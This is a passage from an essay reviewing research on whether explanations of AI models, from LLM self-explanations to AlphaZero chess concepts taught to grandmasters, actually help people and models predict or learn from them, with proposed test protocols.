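Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy in any comparison. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points (p = 0.014). A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = 0.032). Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, many on overlapping data, so chance alone could produce about one such result. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants in the forward test also studied the same examples and answered the same questions twice. A group that repeated everything without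 explanations would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help people predict its verdicts. In one case, a model classified a review with the phrase "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchor method reported that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this verdict. When the review was changed to begin with "a teary film", the model's verdict became negative. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no basis for predicting the new verdict.

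Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings did not detectably predict whether participants answered correctly. A combination of all the methods got some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on participants' accuracy. Developers who choose explanations by asking users which ones they like may therefore pick ones that teach very little.

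### Language models' accounts of themselves

Researchers have since applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that a BLT contains pork, which people in Morocco seldom eat. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

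Their main measure is precision. Let C* be the set of follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) the answer that a reader infers, and o(x′) the model's actual answer:

precision = average over x′ in C* of 1{h(x′) = o(x′)}

For yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, which agrees with Hase and Bansal's result about ratings. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% figure does not show how much the explanations improved those predictions.

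Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied that baseline. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

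normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an increase from 80% to 86% is a normalized gain of 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Most of this benefit did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so even in the worst case the substitutes kept almost nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible reason for an answer evidently helps a reader predict related answers, whichever model gives it. Models' own explanations still had an advantage in every family, which is some evidence that they also contained information about the models that wrote them.

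Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that one should not intervene when the numbers are equal, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

People have gained much less from explanations than models have. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw GPT-4's explanations, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct answer after reading a persuasive explanation.

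Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. The weaker one gained about 31 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15. These gains may be inflated, since the models could apparently decline to guess, but it makes sense that the stronger model gained less because it predicted better to begin with. The type of follow-up question also changed which explanations looked most useful. The same explanation can therefore have very different quality scores R depending on the learner and the test.

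An explanation can also be no help to a capable reader. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from real conversations and tested what caused them. For instance, Gemma misread what a short program does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked strong language models to predict whether such changes would alter a behaviour. Three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, gave these predictors no advantage over the conversation alone.

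The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the descriptions from one tool, which puts activations into words, included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The tools may still be useful, since tools of the same kinds have helped to find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. But the results show that a test should compare an explanation with everything the learner already has.

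The way developers ask for an explanation also affects the explanation they get. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show what edit to an input would change their own decision. Larger models were better at this. One style of prompt produced edits that were smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less likely to change the model's decision.

### Three things a learner might gain

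Predicting a model, performing its task and knowing everything it knows are different achievements, and each needs its own test.

A go player who could predict every move KataGo makes could also play as well as KataGo. When players predict only some of the moves, though, the better predictor may be the worse player. Suppose one player matches KataGo on nine moves out of ten but loses 20 points on the tenth, while another matches it on only five but loses half a point on each of the others. The first predicts KataGo better but loses eight times as many points. When the aim is better play, researchers should measure points lost or games won. If the model makes mistakes, predicting it well can even conflict with doing the task well, since a perfect imitator of the film-review teacher would get 6.5% of reviews wrong.

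*CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) tested performance directly, using explanations written by people. Crowdworkers acting as teachers studied about 15 labelled examples of a task and wrote rules for it, such as that a mushroom with a pungent odour is poisonous. Students who saw only the rules classified 55% of new examples correctly, compared with 64% for the teachers. Adding the rules to a standard language model's input did not improve its performance on new tasks. A model designed to apply each rule separately did up to 18% better, in relative terms, than models without this design. Whether an explanation helps can therefore depend on how the learner uses it.

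Coverage, which Filan asked for, is the hardest of the three to establish. Chen and colleagues measure part of it with a score called generality, which is higher when an explanation implies answers to more varied questions. In their data, generality barely correlated with precision, so an explanation can be accurate but cover very little.

Random tests cannot establish full coverage either. If a player correctly predicts KataGo's move in all of 1,000 random positions, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Those positions might not include any from games against an opponent who copies the bot's moves, which is one of Filan's examples. Examiners would have to search deliberately for unusual situations, and even if they found no gap, one could still exist.

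### Scoring predictions and choosing positions

A commenter on Filan's challenge suggested judging a contestant by the Brier score of their predictions of the bot's moves. The contestant gives each possible move m a probability p_m, and the score is

Brier score = average over positions of [sum over moves m of (p_m − o_m)²]

where o_m is 1 for the move the bot plays and 0 for every other move. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The commenter wanted to require a score of zero and to forbid contestants from running a second copy of the bot or working through its code.

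Unlike accuracy, the Brier score penalises false confidence. Suppose the people in Hong and Roth's study had been 60% sure of each answer before the explanations and 90% sure afterwards. Their accuracy would still have risen by 2 points, but their Brier score would have worsened from 0.47 to 0.61.

A score of zero is impossible if the bot sometimes chooses at random. If it plays each of two moves half the time, the best achievable score for that position is 0.5. Similarly, in Mayne and colleagues' study, even an ideal predictor of Qwen3-32B could have achieved a normalized gain of only 77.8%. For go, researchers can avoid the problem by using the bot's own probabilities as o_m. Open-ended text needs a different approach. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that an explanation may show that a news summary will include the key event, but not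 how the model will word it. A fair question would therefore be about the output's content.

Researchers also have to choose the test positions. If a professional already predicts KataGo's move in 80% of positions, those positions cannot show any improvement. Suppose an explanation lets the professional get half of the remaining 20% right. A test on random positions would show a gain of 10 percentage points, while a test on only the positions where the professional and the bot disagree would show a gain of 50. Detecting the larger gain takes far fewer positions.

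Concentrating on disagreements creates a problem because a player who was guessing will get some of the missed positions right on a second attempt without having learned anything. Researchers should therefore use the missed positions to identify types of disagreement, test the player on new positions of those types, and compare the results with those of players who got no explanation.

The other problem is that an explanation can make correct predictions wrong, as it sometimes did for Saha's students. The test therefore also needs some positions where the player and the bot agree, so that we can weight the accuracy on each kind of position by how common it is. If the player gets 50% of the disagreements right after the lesson but only 95% of the rest, the overall accuracy is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95%, or 86%. The true gain is 6 points, up from 80% before the lesson.

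### Testing an explanation meant for many learners

The following protocol is a proposal, not an established standard. It starts from Pruthi and colleagues' advice to average over varied student models and check the results with the intended users.

1. Define the population of learners and choose a panel that represents it. For go, the panel might include professionals, strong amateurs and several kinds of student network. Variants of one network should count as one learner.
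2. Hold out some kinds of learner completely. Choose or train the explanation on the rest of the panel, so that the held-out learners can reveal whether it relies on habits that only the others have.
3. Give each learner the same examples with the explanation, with a random explanation of the same length, or with none. Use a fresh copy of each student network for each condition, and assign people to conditions at random.
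4. Test everyone without explanations, on the same positions. Include positions where each kind of learner disagrees with the model, because a set chosen for one kind may be too easy for another.
5. Report the average benefit, the lowest benefit for any kind of learner, and the average Kendall correlation between the learners' rankings of the candidate explanations. Give the results for the held-out learners separately.

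For attention highlights in the film-review experiment, the average benefit was 2.48 points, the lowest was 1.45 and the correlation was 0.52. There are no separate figures for held-out learners because no one used part of the panel to choose the method. The crowdworkers were the closest to a held-out kind of learner, and they showed no benefit.

Gains are better than raw scores for finding the worst case, because the weakest learner would usually have the lowest raw score regardless of the explanation. The lowest of many noisy results also tends to look worse than it is, so researchers should retest that learner before they reject an explanation. They should report ordinary gains alongside normalized ones, because dividing by the possible improvement can make a small gain for a strong learner look as large as a big gain for a weak one.

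### Testing an explanation meant for one learner

If an explanation only has to work for one person, that person must take the test, rather than a varied panel, and the result needs several comparisons. This protocol, too, is a proposal that combines precautions from the studies above.

1. Test the learner first, to find out where the learner and the model disagree and to give the explainer something to work from.
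2. Divide the material into comparable topics, such as corner sequences, invasions and endgames. Assign each topic at random to one of four conditions: no explanation, a good generic explanation, an explanation tailored to somebody else, or one tailored to this learner.
3. Keep the study time and the form of the explanations equal, and do not show the explainer the final test positions.
4. Test the learner on new positions without help, both soon afterwards and some weeks later.
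5. Repeat this with other learners and rotate the topics, so that an easy topic does not favour one condition.

Researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters also tested them before and after the lessons. The extra conditions separate the effect of tailoring from practice and from the quality of the explanation. Suppose two players, Aiko and Ben, get these invented scores:

| | Generic explanation | Tailored to Aiko | Tailored to Ben |
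|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | 68 | 75 | 65 |
| Ben | 68 | 78 | 68 |

The players average 71.5 both with their own explanations and with each other's, so matching the explanation to the player made no difference. A researcher who compared the players' own explanations only with the generic one might wrongly conclude that tailoring works, because their own explanations beat it by 3.5 points. The explanation written for Aiko is the best one, and giving it to both players would raise the average to 76.5.

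With only two or three learners, such an experiment can detect only large effects. Researchers can test many more student networks, but they should use one set of inputs to choose each student's explanation and another to score it, so that they don't mistake lucky scores for a gain from tailoring.

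## Teaching experts what game-playing and scientific models know

Few studies trace knowledge from a model's activations to a person's test score. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players lack, and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published the raw scores, and Schut's thesis adds details of the experiment and its weaknesses.

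Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its training included no human games, but McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to find many human concepts in its network. Because probes need labelled examples, they can't find concepts that people don't already have.

### Finding candidate concepts

Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They then compared two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart and both stronger than any human player. By the standard rating formula, the stronger version would score about 61% of the points against the other. They kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves and where the choice changed the stronger version's evaluation. Each of the remaining 3,974 positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late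 in training. Pfau's method for go also searches a bot's training history, but it compares the bot with a particular professional, so each pupil would get different positions.

At each position, the search produces a line of play that it prefers and other lines that it rates lower. The method looks for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the preferred line from the worse ones:

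minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the activation vector at the same point in a worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most of the entries to zero, so v captures as little as possible of the difference between the lines. The conditions also need a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy them all.

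Suppose, for example, that a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 0) in the worse one. After two moves they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). If v must score the preferred line at least 1 higher at both steps, the smallest solution is (1, 0, 0). The vector (1, −1, 0) also works, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 2, not 1. The method therefore attributes AlphaZero's preference to the first activation alone.

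The real layers have 16,384 activations, so a single pair of lines leaves many possible directions. To narrow them down, Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. When AlphaZero seemed to choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

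They chose two of the network's layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which leads to the choice of move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 5% and 3% suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, though it need not be useful or learnable.

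Schut and colleagues also tested the method by using it to find concepts that people already have. For standard strategic themes, such as placing a knight on a strong square, the vectors satisfied the conditions on at least 90% of new examples. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network also made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the vector when it plays. This second test relied on puzzles with known solutions, so it supports the method in general more than any particular new concept.

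### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, which they took to mean that someone else could learn it and use it on a new problem, so they tested the vectors on a machine student.

For each vector, the researchers searched AlphaZero's games for "prototypes", positions where the vector scores the preferred line above a worse one at every step. They randomly split these into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy saved partway through training. They chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, so the student could play chess but apparently did not know the concept. They then trained it to match the finished program's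 move probabilities on the training positions and measured how often the two agreed on the test positions.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students played a concept's positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They also did better than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but this was true on random test positions too. Part of the benefit was therefore evidently a general improvement in play, and the same could be true of people who study prototypes.

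Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts dropped out at this stage. They attribute the figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it does not measure how often students tried to learn a concept and failed. The rule may have excluded so many concepts because, for most of them, every reasonably strong checkpoint already agreed with the finished program too often to serve as a student that didn't yet know the concept.

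The novelty filter asks whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. From each set of games, Schut and colleagues computed a list of basic directions that together account for the activations. They then rebuilt the concept vector as well as they could from the first k directions of each list:

novelty = (error with k directions from human games) − (error with k directions from AlphaZero's games)

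They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. Using the same k for both lists matters because AlphaZero's list is longer and would otherwise have an advantage. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those also passed this one.

A high novelty score shows that a concept is unusual in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still know it. They may rarely get to use it, or they may avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent.

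### Lessons for four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was between 2600 and 2700. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and worked on them at home in three phases:

1. In the first phase, the player had two hours to solve four puzzles for each concept, naming a move and writing down the reasoning.
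2. In the second, the player had one hour to study AlphaZero's main lines of play for the same puzzles.
3. In the third, the player had two hours to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

Schut and colleagues never named the concepts or said which puzzles belonged together, and they showed AlphaZero's lines without commentary. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed faulty reasoning.

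| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 38% | 44% |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 25% | 46% |

The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the percentages in the preprint both fit 7 of 16. Either way, this player solved just one more puzzle than before.

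Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts in the experiment, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight increases, three ties and two decreases that add up to 11 extra puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. A gain of this size is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figures imply. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

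### A concept that a grandmaster learned, and one that a grandmaster did not

One concept combined improving the player's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

In one puzzle from the first phase, this grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then went back to e3. This led to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black had a pawn on h6, which weakened the defences around Black's king. In one critical continuation, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White comes out ahead in this line if the pawn is on h6 but is lost if it isn't.

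In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero played a quiet queen move to prepare the advance of a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". After the lesson, the same grandmaster found a bishop move that forced an enemy rook onto a passive square before White began to play on the other side of the board. In the other puzzle solved after the lesson, the right answer was a bishop move that activated the bishop and made White's planned pawn advance unattractive.

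Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what these positions have in common. To relate their new concepts to familiar ones, they looked for concepts that tended to occur in the same positions. This concept had strong links to gaining space and to recapturing material. But the network contained 29% of all possible links, so one link by itself is little evidence of what a concept means. The player had to infer the idea from four examples, and may have learned something a little different from what the vector represents.

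In her thesis, Schut describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, playing for space while behind in material. In the first phase, the grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn on the kingside but missed the queen move that AlphaZero used to support the attack. In the third phase, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the other side of the board and let Black keep an extra pawn. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could defend the extra pawn with a rook. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing. Schut suggests that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does, and that learning this concept may take more than four examples.

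Both stories are based on only a few puzzles, so the difficulty of the positions could explain the two correct answers out of four or the one mistake.

### Which parts depended on the learner

The study mixed learner-agnostic and learner-specific elements, and no step used information about the individual player:

| Step | Whose knowledge the step takes into account |
|---|---|
| Finding concept vectors | Nobody's |
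| Teachability filter | An earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero |
| Novelty filter | Grandmasters in general, through a pool of their games |
| Choosing puzzles | Top players in general |
| Showing AlphaZero's lines | Nobody's |

To make the puzzles worth a grandmaster's time, Schut also removed by hand any positions that were trivial or where AlphaZero's evaluation was unstable, and kept only those where a version 75 points weaker would have chosen a different move. These conditions suit world-class players as a group, and a club player would probably need different puzzles.

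Schut and colleagues gave the players different concepts only to test as many concepts as possible. They did not match concepts to the players who most needed them. Their results also can't be used to calculate a tailoring gain, which would require scores from several players on the same concepts.

The first phase showed which moves each player missed, and the written notes often showed why. An explainer could have used this information to tailor the hour of study to each player's mistakes, leaving out the 13 puzzles that the players had already solved. But players could still have learned from some of the solved puzzles. One grandmaster, for example, found the pawn advance but missed the queen move behind it.

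Schut argues in her thesis that a single approach to teaching is unlikely to succeed, because people form different versions of the same concept. Her own experiment gives little support to a strong form of this claim, since all four players improved after much the same kind of lesson. But the players were unusually similar. People who play at that level share a vocabulary, thousands of memorised positions and long practice at learning from examples, so lines of play without words were enough to explain the concepts. She suggests that other groups may need different methods.

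She also proposes letting players test their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why a move they preferred is worse. This would make the lesson learner-specific without anyone having to model the learner, because each player would choose what to ask.

### A student that shares the teacher's network

The teachability filter works only to the extent that its student resembles a grandmaster. Schut warns that teaching another AI system may differ inherently from teaching people, and the differences here are large. The student has the teacher's architecture and an earlier version of its parameters, and normal training would have turned it into the teacher. It may therefore learn a concept easily because it already represents chess in a way that leads to that concept. For much the same reason, Pruthi and colleagues recommended testing explanations on students with different architectures.

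The student also learned in a way that people cannot. It trained on each position 50 times, using the probability AlphaZero gave to every legal move, and updated its parameters after each pass. A grandmaster had an hour for 12 or 16 positions. But the student chose moves without search, whereas a grandmaster can calculate many moves ahead. The filter could therefore have discarded concepts that people would learn easily, and nobody would know, because the players saw only concepts that had passed.

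It would be useful to check whether grandmasters improved most on the concepts that machine students learned fastest, but with 13 concepts and four puzzles per phase, the comparison would be very imprecise. Schut instead suggests building models that simulate human learners, which would bring the filter closer to the explicit learner models that Yang, Folke and Shafto called for.

### Other explanations for the improvement

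Every player had the lesson on a concept before taking the third-phase puzzles for it, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and the improvement could have other causes. One is priming, since a player who has spent an hour looking at AlphaZero's surprising moves might consider surprising moves more often. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the gain, but argue that players who routinely work with chess programs are less susceptible to it than weaker players would be. Schut adds that learning to look for the patterns a strong program would consider is valuable in itself. That is true if the aim is better chess, but such learning would not show that anyone had extracted a particular concept from AlphaZero.

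The simplest control would omit the lesson for some of each player's concepts, as in the four-condition test for a single learner described earlier. This would require more puzzles than the original experiment had. Even if the lesson caused the whole rise from 25% to 46%, researchers would need about 80 final puzzles with the lesson and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. With four players, each would have to attempt 40 puzzles, which would take nearly seven hours at the original experiment's pace.

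Using different puzzles in the first and third phases prevented players from repeating remembered answers. The puzzles were allocated randomly, so neither phase should have been easier on average, but with four puzzles per concept, one phase could well have been easier by chance. This chance variation affects the individual results more than the total. The player who began with no correct answers gained the most and the player who began with six gained the least, as one would expect if some of the early scores were unusually low or high by chance.

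The scoring may also have missed some learning. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their third-phase notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut suggests they may have learned the idea but still trusted familiar strategies more.

AlphaZero's move is also not always the best one to learn. In one puzzle, it forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that many other moves also led to a draw, without any risk, and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero trained against itself, so nothing in its training favored draws that are hard for a human to defend. In another puzzle, which Schut presents as a shortcoming of the selection method, several moves were equally reasonable and the player could not guess which one AlphaZero would choose. Schut had kept puzzles where the best move was only slightly better than the alternatives because a stricter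 rule would have removed the strategic positions and left mostly forced wins.

Even a perfect result would have covered only a small part of what AlphaZero knows, whereas Filan's go challenge is to learn everything a go model knows. Schut estimates that the grandmasters tested 10% of the concepts her method found, so it found about 130 in total. The method searched fewer than a tenth of the network's layers, looked only for concepts that AlphaZero learned late, and assumed that each one corresponds to a single direction.

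### Players who teach themselves

Go professionals have learned from AI on a much larger scale without anyone extracting concepts for them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals made better decisions after superhuman go programs became available. Players mostly study with the same analysis tools, which show the highest-rated moves, the predicted continuations and an estimate of who is ahead for any position a player enters.

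These tools are learner-agnostic, since two players who enter the same position get the same analysis. Players do the tailoring themselves by choosing which positions to enter and which continuations to follow. A professional who has just lost a game, for example, can go straight to the losing move. This is in effect the "lazy" explanation that Nisan proposed, and it has the weakness Adam Shimi pointed out, which is that the player has to think of the question. Schut and colleagues similarly criticize how chess players use engines. People who look for patterns in a program's moves interpret them using concepts they already have, so they may overlook ideas that don't fit. Schut and colleagues searched for concept vectors in order to find positions that no player would have thought to ask about.

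The go result concerns the quality of real decisions by a whole profession, which matters more than a score on 12 puzzles, but it is harder to interpret. Every professional got access to the programs at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the programs' effect from other changes in the profession. It is also hard to tell understanding from memorisation. Shin Jin-seo, for example, got through a complicated corner sequence against KataGo by remembering the program's answers.

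Schut describes how chess preparation has also shifted towards finding and memorising the ideas that engines generate. Because their opponents do the same, players look for positions that are easy for an engine but difficult for a person who has not prepared them. During a game, they try to judge whether the opponent is still following memorised analysis, and may use body language or the time they take to move to mislead the opponent about their own preparation. The engine has none of this knowledge. Testing how well players predict the engine would therefore not measure it, while testing their results would measure it together with everything they learned about the game itself.

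### Hypotheses offered to every scientist

Researchers can also extract knowledge from a scientific model and publish it as a claim about the world. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire took this approach to look for biomarkers, or measurable signs, of Alzheimer's disease.

Suppose a model predicts a disease from blood samples, and researchers find that it relies on the ratio of two proteins. They can publish the ratio as a possible biomarker, and any laboratory can measure it in new patients. The claim and the test are the same for every reader. If the ratio distinguishes new patients from healthy people, the hypothesis gains support, whether or not a particular biologist found the explanation easy to follow.

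A learner's score would be the wrong test here. The patients' samples may all have come from one hospital, which stored them in a way that altered the ratio. A scientist who learned the rule would then predict the model's outputs very well but know nothing about the disease. Measuring the ratio in samples from other hospitals would expose the mistake, but further testing on the original model could not.

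An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Schut points out that when the aim is to give people new knowledge, a concept's usefulness can matter more than whether the model uses it. If the model relies on something correlated with the ratio rather than on the ratio itself, the researchers' explanation is unfaithful, but the ratio could still be a good biomarker.

Chess and go have no equivalent of a new group of patients. Researchers can play a position out many times to see whether the recommended move wins, as Schut did to check AlphaZero's evaluations before choosing puzzles. But copies of AlphaZero played those games, so a mistake they all shared could have gone unnoticed.
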